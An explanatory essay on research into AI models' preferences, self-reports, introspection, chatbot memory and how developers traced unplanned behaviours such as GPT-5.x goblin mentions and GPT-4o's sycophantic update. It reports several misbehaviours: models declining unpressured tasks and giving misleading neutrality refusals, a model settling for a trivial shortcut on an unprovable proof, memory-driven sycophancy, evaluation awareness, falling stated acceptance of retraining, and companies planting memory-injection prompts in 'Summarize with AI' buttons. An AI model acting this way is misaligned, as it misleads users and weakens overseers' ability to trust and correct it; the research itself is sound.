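The average is stronger evidence than the count of 28. Each combination involved about 300 comparisons, and Zhou and Ackerman corrected for testing 28 combinations at once, so the preferred side had to win about 59% of comparisons to count as a success. That test could easily have missed a modest effect in a single model. But the upper end of the interval for the average is 53.6%, so any general effect of a preferred prize is far smaller than the effect of asking for more effort. Larger gaps between the two prizes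 in a model's ranking did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not change the result.

One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The researchers replied that the harmful prizes had an effect in the same scenario, and that the models' written reasoning seldom expressed suspicion. The first reply is weak, since a mention of bioweapons may trigger trained caution whether or not the model believes the sponsor is real. The second is better. The researchers also made no comparison with humans, and a professional translator who would much rather save elephants than cockroaches might translate a page equally well to help either.

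The experiment tested only one way a preference could matter. The models could not choose their task, the researchers removed refusals before judging the harmful prizes, and each job ended after one piece of writing. A preference might still affect which job a model takes, whether it agrees to help, or what it does over several hours of work with tools. Cost also kept Zhou and Ackerman from testing the latest frontier models.

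### Advice, refusals and tasks nobody insists on

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, ranked 72 possible donation recipients by the preferences of each of five unnamed frontier models. In separate conversations, they asked each model which of two recipients the user should give money to. The rankings from this advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the preference rankings. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations with their preferences were 0.80 to 0.91. These results make the suggestion in the researchers' post that worrying preferences found by paired choices are probably not a safety concern look too broad.

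The transfer is strong, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues admit may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. The result still matters to someone who wants impartial advice, because they can't tell from the answer what preference is behind it.

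Preferences also correlated with refusals, which are further removed from the original question. Models often declined to recommend a recipient, so the software repeated each request up to 100 times until it got an answer. All five models took more attempts when the pair included recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models explained that giving is a personal decision in 51–61% of refusals for the least preferred quarter of recipients and 96–99% for the most preferred quarter. For the least preferred, these models more often said that they had to stay neutral, which a user who saw only one such refusal would take for a general rule.

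A common cause might explain both the rankings and the refusals. If a model were trained to avoid controversial recipients, it would rank them low, recommend them less and refuse more often, even if the ranking had no influence on the refusals. Slama and colleagues describe their results as correlations, which they think probably reflect associations learned from training data rather than the pursuit of goals.

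The effects on task performance were much weaker. The models answered yes/no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, but by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. These results are less informative than the essay comparison, because extra effort may raise scores on a reading test as little as on the benchmarks that Zhou and Ackerman abandoned.

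Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking challenges, and found no significant effect. They caution that these tests could have missed a small effect. Each model attempted 16 hacking challenges five times for each of its five favourite and five least favourite recipients, making 400 attempts for each group. If a model solved 80% of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about five or six percentage points, even if every attempt were independent, so an effect the size of the one on BoolQ would have been too small to detect.

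One explanation for this pattern is that training a model to be helpful overrides its preferences when the user sets a specific task, but lets them influence its answer when the user asks for an opinion. Slama and colleagues suggest something similar. A test by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, supports this explanation; Anthropic summarises the findings in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of the model wrote cheerful corporate prose without protest when instructed to. When told that the user didn't care whether the work got done, they declined many of these tasks, but not other mundane ones. Removing the pressure to comply is a simple way to expose a preference, and researchers could use it with other kinds of work.

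Eleos also found that the model's reported preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose. The model reported liking creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. In Anthropic's own tournament, however, Mythos Preview favoured complex and novel work. The two groups used different tests, and Eleos worked with unfinished versions of the model, so the results may not conflict. Even so, it is not yet safe to predict from a general preference for complex tasks what Mythos Preview will choose in a new setting.

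A similar gap appears when models play strategic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about a partner's payoff and about the environment, first from their answers to questions designed to measure such preferences and then from their moves in games. The models gave both concerns more weight in their answers than in their moves. An operator who relied on the answers would overestimate how generously the model would negotiate.

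### Can a model's account of itself be trusted?

Asking a model about its preferences is an easy way to check the ranking, but the answers may reflect how developers trained the model to talk about itself. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution that describes how the company wants Claude to behave and calls Claude's moral status uncertain. Anthropic also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, to link Mythos Preview's statements of doubt about its own experiences to its character training.

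Claude Opus 5's own answers raise this problem. Anthropic had another model interview it about 25 times on each of 41 questions about its circumstances. In 96.9% of its responses, Opus 5 wrote that its reports were unreliable because it could not introspect well, and in 74.1% that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic agrees that the concern is valid, but doubts that the model raises it because of advanced self-awareness. The training data may contain more discussion of how training could distort such reports. If so, the doubts the model expresses are as uninformative as the contentment it expresses, and a model trained on different text might have expressed confidence with no better reason.

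Anthropic gives some reasons to trust recent models' answers about themselves slightly more. Claude Opus 4.6 began 54% of its answers about its circumstances with the same few words, while at most 8% of Mythos Preview's answers shared any five-word sequence. Mythos Preview's views were also harder for an interviewer to change. When interviewers asked Opus 5 leading questions in opposite directions, its average rating of its own situation differed by only 0.58 points on a seven-point scale.

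Critics of the assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, think this kind of consistency across wordings can be a bad sign. Some of the questions had such a loaded, positive framing that a candid respondent might have reacted to them differently from the neutral versions. These critics argue that the model had learned which answers its evaluators approved of, so varying the wording showed only that it was good at giving them.

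The criticism is plausible, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against it, because answers that changed with the question would also look unreliable. A better test would compare answers given in an obvious welfare interview with answers to the same question during ordinary work. A large difference would suggest evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. The answers given during ordinary work would not necessarily be the true ones, since training and context shape those too.

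Anthropic continues to ask because it thinks that models may have interests that matter morally, and that giving those interests too much or too little weight could be a serious mistake. It combines self-reports with behaviour and internal measurements, and regards agreement among them as modest evidence that they all track something real. It also interviews unfinished versions of a model at regular intervals. During the later part of Opus 5's post-training, the model's stated acceptance of being trained and having its values modified fell from 7.4 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale, although Anthropic says it does not train for either answer on the questions it asks. Nobody knows what caused the change, but repeated interviews show when a stated attitude appeared, which helps trace an unplanned habit even if the model has no insight into itself.

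### Planting a thought and asking about it

Researchers can check a model's report only against something they already know. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by putting a known state into the network. To represent text in capital letters, for example, Lindsey subtracted the model's activations on an ordinary prompt from its activations on a prompt in capitals, the same kind of subtraction that produces persona vectors. Adding the result to the model's activations during another conversation "injects" the concept without changing the text the model receives.

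The prompt tells the model beforehand that this might happen. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of the same ability, the prompt says that the researcher will inject a thought about a specific word on half of the trials, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. When Lindsey injected the capitals pattern into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an unexpected thought related to loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in this way about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the pattern at the right strength and the right layer (stage of processing).

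Lindsey sets four conditions for calling such a report introspective:

- it is accurate;
- it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report;
- the influence runs inside the network, and not through text the model has already written and can read back;
- the model represents the fact that it is in that state, and does not merely blurt the concept out.

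The experiment supports the first three. The model detected the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer. The evidence for the fourth is indirect, as Lindsey acknowledges. The rest of what the model wrote, such as a remark that the thought stood out unnaturally, may have been made up.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the irrelevant word "bread" into a conversation as the model's answer to a question, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that answer, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its account of its own intention therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the transcript, and altering those activations can produce a false account.

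*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the first experiment with two open-weight models, a Qwen and a Llama, using 821 concepts. Both models often detected an injection, and neither raised a false alarm in a total of 80 control trials. But they frequently named the wrong concept, often guessing apples, so they seemed to detect that something had happened without identifying what it was.

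Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned even that. An experiment with only normal and injected trials can't show whether a model detects that its activations were altered or just that something is unusual. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt pushed the model strongly towards a concept but nothing was injected. Four open-weight models often reported injections on these trials too, even after instructions to tell the two apart. A simple detector of unusually large activations could do as well on the original test.

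Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations, which had been taken as a sign of introspection. Simple classifiers that used only the input words, before the network had processed them in context, did at least as well. A model can therefore appear to know its own state when its predictions rely only on the input text. This second criticism doesn't apply to concept injection, where the text stays the same. Singh and colleagues also could not show that the Claude models Lindsey used confuse prompts with injections as well, because they had no access to those models' internals.

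A planted word is also very different from a preference. Singh and colleagues describe a closer test by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. The models could then report those weights accurately, with controls to prevent them from inferring the weights from the input. This is good evidence that a self-report can match what drives a choice. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing the decision as it happened. Stored knowledge would be good enough for predicting behaviour until further training changed the behaviour but not the stored description.

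### Comparing preferences with internal states

A linear probe offers a way to look for a preference without asking the model anything. Suppose a researcher wants to detect fear. She collects some stories in which a character is afraid and some in which nobody is, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h. The probe is a second list of the same length, w, with a constant b. It gives each text a score:

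score = w · h + b

Here w · h means multiplying each activation by its matching weight and adding up the results. Software adjusts w and b until frightened stories score high and the others low. Because activations contain thousands of numbers, a probe can easily fit a small training set by chance, so the researcher then tests it on new stories. She should also try a probe on the raw input words. If that works equally well, the model's later processing has added little that the probe needs.

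Anthropic built probes for emotion concepts from invented stories about characters with specified emotions. It then gave Mythos Preview each task from the model's preference tournament, read the probes at the last token before the response, and correlated the readings with the tasks' Elo scores. The strongest positive correlations were with "awestruck" (0.50), "amazed" (0.49) and "infatuated" (0.47), and the strongest negative ones were with "indifferent" (−0.61), "resigned" (−0.54) and "docile" (−0.54).

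Across the four Claude models Anthropic tested, task preference correlated with arousal (how intense an emotion is) at 0.35 to 0.43, while its correlation with valence (how pleasant the emotion is) ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. For Opus 4.6, one of the three strongest positive correlations was with "enraged". Anthropic interprets these results as showing that the models represent more engagement on preferred tasks but not necessarily more positive feeling, which makes sense if many of those tasks involve hard problems or people in trouble.

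Anthropic also compared the probes with what Mythos Preview wrote. It asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances and had another language model rate the emotion in each answer. These ratings correlated only moderately with the probe readings, from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence. Some of the disagreement came from answers that described an emotion without sounding emotional. In one, the model wrote about "something that functions like resistance". The rater considered the tone merely curious, but the probe reading for depression was two standard deviations above average.

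None of these correlations shows that the represented state caused the choice, because the content of a task could produce both. A strange and difficult task might raise the "awestruck" reading, and the model might choose it for some unrelated reason. Anthropic found another internal feature, which responds to intellectual tasks with many parts, that correlated with Elo at 0.47, about as strongly as the leading emotions did. The readings may also reflect someone else's emotions, since Anthropic warns that its probes respond to those of any character in the text, including the user. When the prompt asked which task was most helpful, the emotion most strongly associated with a high ranking was "desperate", at 0.48, perhaps because people who badly need help are often desperate.

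Tracking a probe's reading through a single task gives somewhat better evidence, because the task stays the same. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The "desperate" reading rose as attempts failed and dropped when the model settled for proving a trivial special case. But repeated failure could have raised the reading and, separately, made a shortcut more likely.

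To test whether an internal state causes a preference, researchers have to change the state while keeping the task the same. Anthropic reports that adding emotion vectors to a model's activations can shift its preferences in the expected direction, so representations of this kind can influence choices. This does not show how much they contributed to the ranking of 3,600 tasks, because adding a large enough vector may change a choice that the state would not normally affect. A more direct experiment would repeat the tournament twice, once while suppressing the "awestruck" direction and once while suppressing a random direction by the same amount. If suppressing the "awestruck" direction changed the ranking no more than suppressing the random one, the model's preference for inventing languages would need another explanation, however well the probe predicted it.

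## Why does a chatbot seem to remember someone, and how can that be tested?

Some users report that a chatbot recognises them in a chat that should contain nothing about them. In *Emergence in GPT-4o*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user called Jules describes months of conversations in which GPT-4o kept returning to the same tone and personality, even with memory switched off. Jules calls this personality Ren. Another user, Ryan, writes that a voice called Solas comes back in new chats without memory, though "not always instantly", and that it becomes clearer the more he and the chatbot treat each other as familiar.

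Jules tells a story about Lyra, a persona that GPT-4o had developed with a user in another country. Jules thought Lyra sounded like Ren, showed Ren a short excerpt from the other user's conversation, and asked, "Do you recognize the tone?" GPT-4o replied, "That's me talking to you." Jules then asked what feminine name it would choose, and it chose Lyra, a name that Jules says had never come up in their chats.

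The reply about the tone was wrong. GPT-4o had written the excerpt, but in somebody else's conversation. The question also encouraged the model to say yes. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such questions with 200 that referred to plausible but invented memories. A score of 100 meant that the model fully resisted the invention. Without any memory system, GPT-4o mini scored 68, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen3 models scored between 26 and 37. Models with no record of the user still often went along with the false memory, so a yes to "do you remember me?" is very weak evidence that a chatbot remembers anyone.

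The name is harder to dismiss, but nobody knows how often GPT-4o would choose "Lyra" if strangers showed it the same excerpt and asked the same question. If it did so one time in 20, and 200 users made comparisons like this one, about ten would get a match. Those ten would be much more likely to post their results than the other 190.

### Possible causes and the traces they leave

A model keeps nothing between requests unless software stores it, so a chatbot can only really recognise a user if information about them has reached its context or weights. It can seem to recognise a user without that information if its response would have suited a stranger equally well. A developer can usually tell the two cases apart if it kept the full context and privacy rules allow its staff to read it.

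| Possible cause | What the developer's records would show |
|---|---|
| Text still in the conversation | The detail in the message history sent with the request |
| Saved memory or past chat | A stored entry, or a search that returned the old chat |
| Custom instructions | The user's standing instructions, attached to the request |
| Connected file or app | A search of the file or inbox, and the passage it returned |
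| Text memorised in training | No such detail in the context, but a match in the training data |
| Later training on user chats | The user's old chat in the training data of a newer version |
| Software fault | Another account's text in the context, or a reply sent to the wrong account |
| Guess that fits many people | No source for the detail, and similar replies to strangers |
| Cues in the user's writing | Only the current messages, which get similar replies from any account |
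| Shared default persona | The same style in chats with many unrelated users |

A chatbot can seem to remember someone because of text already in the conversation, which is easy to overlook. Someone who opens a new chat with a pet name from last week has given the chatbot part of what it will seem to remember. A model's earlier output can influence its later output when somebody supplies it again.

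A chatbot can also infer things from users' writing that they don't remember telling it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students at US colleges, an average of 90 queries each, and had models infer the students' political views from it. By the students' own ratings, GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences were somewhat accurate for 71% of them and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. Some students may have stated their views outright, and one opening message would reveal much less than 90 queries.

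Strangers may report similar characters because GPT-4o drifts away from its default assistant persona in emotional conversations, as the models Lu and colleagues studied did. Users who have long, intimate conversations with it could then each meet much the same character and think it is theirs alone.

Ryan's report fits these explanations well. If the voice becomes clearer as he treats it as familiar, his messages may be producing it. He could check by having a stranger send the same opening messages from a new account. If readers who didn't know whose replies they were reading couldn't tell the two sets apart, the messages would be enough to produce Solas without any record of Ryan.

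### How current memory features work

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have features that find information about a user and put it into the context. Users can easily miss this, partly because the features have changed a lot in two years.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, the chatbot saved details during a conversation, usually after a clear cue such as "remember". Since April 2025, it has also built memories in the background from many past chats, a process OpenAI calls dreaming. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a much more capable version in June 2026. A user may mention a camera in passing and get advice for that model months later.

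ChatGPT can also draw on custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. If the setting to refer to past chats is on, ChatGPT may use the name on the account, which may explain some complaints that it used names people had never given it. A list of sources may appear below a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, so a missing source doesn't prove that ChatGPT used no stored information.

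Claude saves memories as separate topics during a conversation, making them available in the next one. It can also search past chats when asked. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that these searches appear in the conversation as tool calls, with links to the original chats. Claude shares its memory with Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating longer tasks, so a detail the user mentioned only in a Cowork task may appear in a new chat.

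Google calls Gemini's method "context packing". A user's emails and photos often far exceed the one million tokens that Gemini 3 could take in at once, so software searches them and selects what seems relevant. This can produce a false memory from a real document. For example, Gemini might find a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets and conclude that the user loves heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). Google leaves connected apps off by default, but *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes a separate memory setting that is on by default.

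A chatbot can also receive information from another company's product. In March 2026 Google began letting people import memories and chat history from other AI apps into Gemini, as Sanglaji (2026) announced in *Make the switch*. On a user's first day with Gemini, it might then mention something the user had told only ChatGPT.

Other companies have tried to add to what chatbots remember about users. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found 31 companies had embedded more than 50 different prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told chatbots to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. If such a prompt worked, a chatbot could later "remember" a preference that the user never had.

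In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. CJR reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology tested chatbots in July 2025 and found that they sometimes brought back memories she had asked them to delete.

### What chatbots store, and how it changes their answers

ChatGPT saves most memories without the user asking it to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the 2,050 saved memories in these histories followed an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few that users phrased differently.

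About 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% described something psychological, such as a user's fear of failure. GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on the psychological categories but only 73% on personal data, so the 28% is a rough figure. Dash and colleagues also found that 84% of memories came directly from what the user had written. The other 16% may include inferences the user would not recognise as their own words.

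Dash and colleagues could trace each memory to the message that triggered it because ChatGPT's memory tool had left an entry next to that message in the exported conversation. Users can look for the same entries in their own exports. Memories that ChatGPT builds in the background may not leave such an entry, because it doesn't write them during a chat.

Stored information often appears in answers where it isn't wanted. Hu and colleagues added four memory systems to six models and asked questions unrelated to the user's stored interests. On a scale where 100 means no unnecessary personal references, GPT-4o mini scored almost 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it. The memory systems usually returned something even when they held nothing relevant, and the models gave each returned token more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. The study did not test the memory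 features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which may be more selective. But Venkatachary acknowledges the same fault in Gemini, which may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them.

Memory can also make a chatbot more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. For questions that should get the same neutral answer whoever asks, *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as a stored belief or personal attribute pulling the answer towards the user's views. Some questions do call for the user's history, so *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires.

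Jain and colleagues measured sycophancy by asking models for advice on personal conflicts and checking whether the answers suggested that the user had done something wrong. Adding a memory profile of the user increased agreeableness by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also became 9% more agreeable, and Llama 4 Scout 15%, after synthetic conversations with no real user, so some of the increase did not depend on knowing the user. A chatbot that becomes warmer over a long chat may therefore seem to know someone better without having learned anything about them. To separate these effects, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares profiles that match the user with profiles that don't. If an answer is warmer with either profile, the warmth can't be a response to that user.

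### Planting a fact

A user can test whether a chatbot retains information by giving it a fact that it couldn't guess. Suppose a researcher makes a list of 1,000 ordinary words. In each of 200 trials, software picks a word at random, and she tells the chatbot that the word is the name of her imaginary boat. She then opens a separate session that should have no access to the first and asks for the boat's name. The chatbot has to answer with a word from the list.

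If no information about the word reaches the chatbot, the chance of a correct answer is at most one in 1,000 per trial, so the expected number of correct answers in 200 trials is at most 0.2. This holds even if the chatbot produces some words more often than others. A model that answers "ocean" every time will be right only when the software has picked "ocean". The calculation fails if the researcher picks the words herself, because she may tend to choose the same words that the model tends to produce.

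| Correct answers in 200 trials | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.0002% |

One hit is unremarkable. If 1,000 people ran the whole test, about 17 would get two or more hits by luck, and they might well post about it. Five hits would be strong evidence that information had somehow reached the second session, because luck would produce that many only about twice in a million tests.

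The second session needs careful preparation to keep stored memories out. In ChatGPT, even a temporary chat can use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before it starts. In Claude, turning memory off before the first message blocks both saved memories and searches of past chats, but the chat stays in the user's history, so a later test session could find and use it. Gemini has a switch that turns off personalisation for a single chat, though it can still use anything from earlier in that chat. The researcher should also run half of the trials from a clean account with no connected apps, imported memories or custom instructions.

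She should ask the question without knowing the word, because otherwise she may hint at it or accept a near miss. A script should therefore send one fixed question and count only exact matches. The same script should put the question to users who were never told the word, and score their answers against it. If they also get hits, the question is probably giving the word away, or the software isn't picking words at random. These users are mainly there to check the procedure. Five hits against none in equal groups of 200 would be fairly weak evidence by itself, because if the groups did not differ, all five hits would fall in the first group about 3% of the time. Five hits are so convincing because the chance of a hit is known to be one in 1,000.

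The test also needs some trials with memory on, to show that the question can bring out a word the chatbot has stored. Even then, the chatbot will sometimes miss, so one wrong answer doesn't show that nothing was stored. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own measurements, in which ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Zero hits in 200 trials with memory off also wouldn't rule out a fault that lets information through once in every 100 chats.

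After five hits, the researcher would still need to find out how the words got through. If all five came from the account that had been given the words, she would suspect the memory settings. She could then delete the saved memories, disconnect the apps and clear the custom instructions one at a time, repeating the test after each change. Hits from the clean account would point to something more serious, such as a software fault that mixes up users' data. The developer could determine the cause by searching the model's context for the word in each successful trial.

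### Why a good description is not enough

Suppose a chatbot tells a user in a new chat, "You are creative and going through a change," and the user finds this uncannily accurate. If 80% of people would agree with the same description, the user's agreement can multiply the odds that the chatbot knew something about them by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. Correctly naming a word picked at random from a list of 1,000 can multiply those odds by up to 1,000. Adding more flattering descriptions helps less than it seems to, because someone who accepts one will probably accept the next.

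Another story from Jules has this weakness. A friend mentioned the name Jules to a GPT-4o persona called Kael, which responded as if the name were familiar and linked it to tension, intrusion and testing. Jules, who had joked with chatbots about stress-testing them, found this apt. Many people who discuss chatbots with their friends could find something apt in the same description. The friend could have tried ten other names in ten new chats, then asked people who knew none of the ten to match each description to a name.

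Researchers can test vague descriptions by having users choose between them. Suppose 20 users each send the same opening message from their own account and ask for a description of themselves. Each user then sees their own description and another user's, unlabelled, and picks the one that fits better. If the descriptions contain no information about the users, about ten will pick their own. If 15 or more do, luck is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only about 2% of the time.

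### What training can retain

A model can reproduce some of its training text, including facts about people who have been written about online. If a chatbot names an article that a user published in 2023, it may have been trained on the article. A developer can look for the article in the training data. An outsider can ask an older model, whose training ended before the article appeared, the same question. If that model also names the article, memorisation can't be the reason.

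Models memorise text much more readily when it appears many times in their training data, so their recall of famous books is a poor guide to what they retain about a private person. A remark somebody made once, in one chat, is among the least likely things for a model to retain in recognisable form, though it is possible.

Companies train on some conversations. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. By default, it does not use content from business accounts. Venkatachary explains that Google trains Gemini on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to produce those responses, but not directly on users' Gmail inboxes. A detail from an email could therefore reach the training data indirectly.

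The timing of a planted fact can separate training from the other causes. If the weights stay fixed, a model released on Monday can't have learned a word planted on Tuesday, so any hits that week came through the context. The researcher can hold some of her words in reserve and ask about them from a clean account when a new version comes out. Hits that began only with the new version would suggest that it learned the words in training.

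This reasoning would fail for a model that changes its weights while in use. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offline memory, which is fixed once training ends, from online memory, which a model updates as it runs. It surveys several designs, such as Titans, that update some of the model's parameters during use. If a developer deployed such a model and kept those updates between sessions, the developer would have to log them, because records of the context would no longer show everything the model had retained.

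### Adapting within one conversation

A chatbot can also pick up habits during a conversation, and these are easy to mistake for memory of the user from earlier conversations. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether, without being reminded, 17 models apply something they have just learned. Each of the 300 items takes up about 500 tokens. The model learns a rule or has an experience, reads distracting material, and then faces a situation where the earlier lesson applies, with only its first attempt counted.

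A third of the items teach a procedure, such as an invented operation in which a Ω b means 2a + b². Another third link a cue with a bad result, such as a tool that keeps failing, and test whether the model avoids the cue next time. In the rest, the model reads either a vivid passage, such as one about an Arctic expedition, or a dull technical one, and later has to invent something like a product name. Another model scores how much of the vivid theme appears in the answer.

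DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score of any model, 65.3%, which is the average of its scores on procedures (76.3%), cues (69.7%) and themes (49.9%). Models scored much higher on average when they had to adopt a preference (75.0%) than when they had to stop doing something (17.6%). Five doctoral students in computer science scored 100% on every part.

The overall figure probably overstates how far the models trail people. The theme score measures the strength of an influence, and the top band in its scoring guide ends at 95, so the students' score of 100% is hard to explain. At least eight models scored above 70% on procedures, where an answer is either right or wrong.

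The test by Qin and colleagues doesn't measure memory between sessions, because all three stages are in the context when the model answers. A stateless model could get a perfect score while a chatbot that secretly kept a file on every user did badly. To measure memory between sessions, Qin and colleagues would have to put the last stage in a new chat without the first two, where a stateless model could only guess what a Ω b means.

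## How do developers notice and trace a behaviour they did not plan?

A developer that suspects a problem can write a test for it. To check for flattery, for example, it can collect questions that invite flattery, have a grader (a model or rule that labels outputs) mark the answers, and repeat the test before each release. But if the developer hasn't thought of a behaviour, somebody or something has to notice it before anyone can write a test. At OpenAI, the first to notice has often been a user or an employee with a vague sense that the model had changed.

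### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI first counted GPT-5.1's verbal tics in November 2025, after complaints about its overfamiliar tone. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, and a large percentage rise in a rare word may be small in absolute terms.

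GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later, and this time OpenAI split the count by personality setting. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblins, so all the other responses, 97.5% of the total, produced 33.3%. That Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the others follows from dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses:

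(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

The total number of mentions cancels out of this calculation, so readers can't tell from the ratio whether a typical Nerdy user saw a goblin mentioned every day or once a month.

OpenAI points out that a fashion in internet writing would have spread the behaviour more evenly. But its concentration in the Nerdy personality could still have come from the system prompt, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. People who choose that personality may also ask more about fantasy games.

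OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward was higher for answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would happen in about half of the datasets by chance. A result of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 out of 21), and even with that few, chance would produce a result at least this lopsided only about 1% of the time, assuming the datasets are independent.

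This comparison doesn't quite prove that the reward favoured the word itself, because answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again. Training would make mentions of goblins more common either way, so the distinction matters little for explaining the habit.

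The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without it, from a lower starting point. OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred to responses without the prompt.

Reusing the model's own outputs probably made the problem worse. Developers often train later models to imitate answers that a model wrote during reward training. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so imitating them made goblins more likely to appear in the next batch of answers. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so developers need to read the passages as well as count the words.

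An outsider could have done only part of this work:

| Step | Could an outsider do it? |
|---|---|
| Count words before and after a release | Yes, in saved or newly generated answers |
| Compare Nerdy with other settings | Yes, by running the same prompts in each, but without the shares of real traffic |
| Compare reward scores for answers to one task | No |
| Track mentions during training | No |
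| Search the fine-tuning examples | No, unless the developer publishes them |

Outsiders could have shown that the habit existed and that the Nerdy setting made it much stronger, but they would probably have blamed the prompt, which was only part of the cause.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often, but this is not evidence that the model itself had changed, because the setting that produced most of the mentions was gone. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT.

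Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction against it. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". It suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users can check whether the model still mentions goblins.

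### A known problem that nobody tested for

OpenAI missed a more serious change in behaviour more than six months before it first counted mentions of goblins. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

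OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked it. The tests it did run, including those of behaviour, generally had good results. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy.

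OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favourable, even though some testers felt uneasy about it. It later called this the wrong decision. In hindsight the testers were right, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved at the time.

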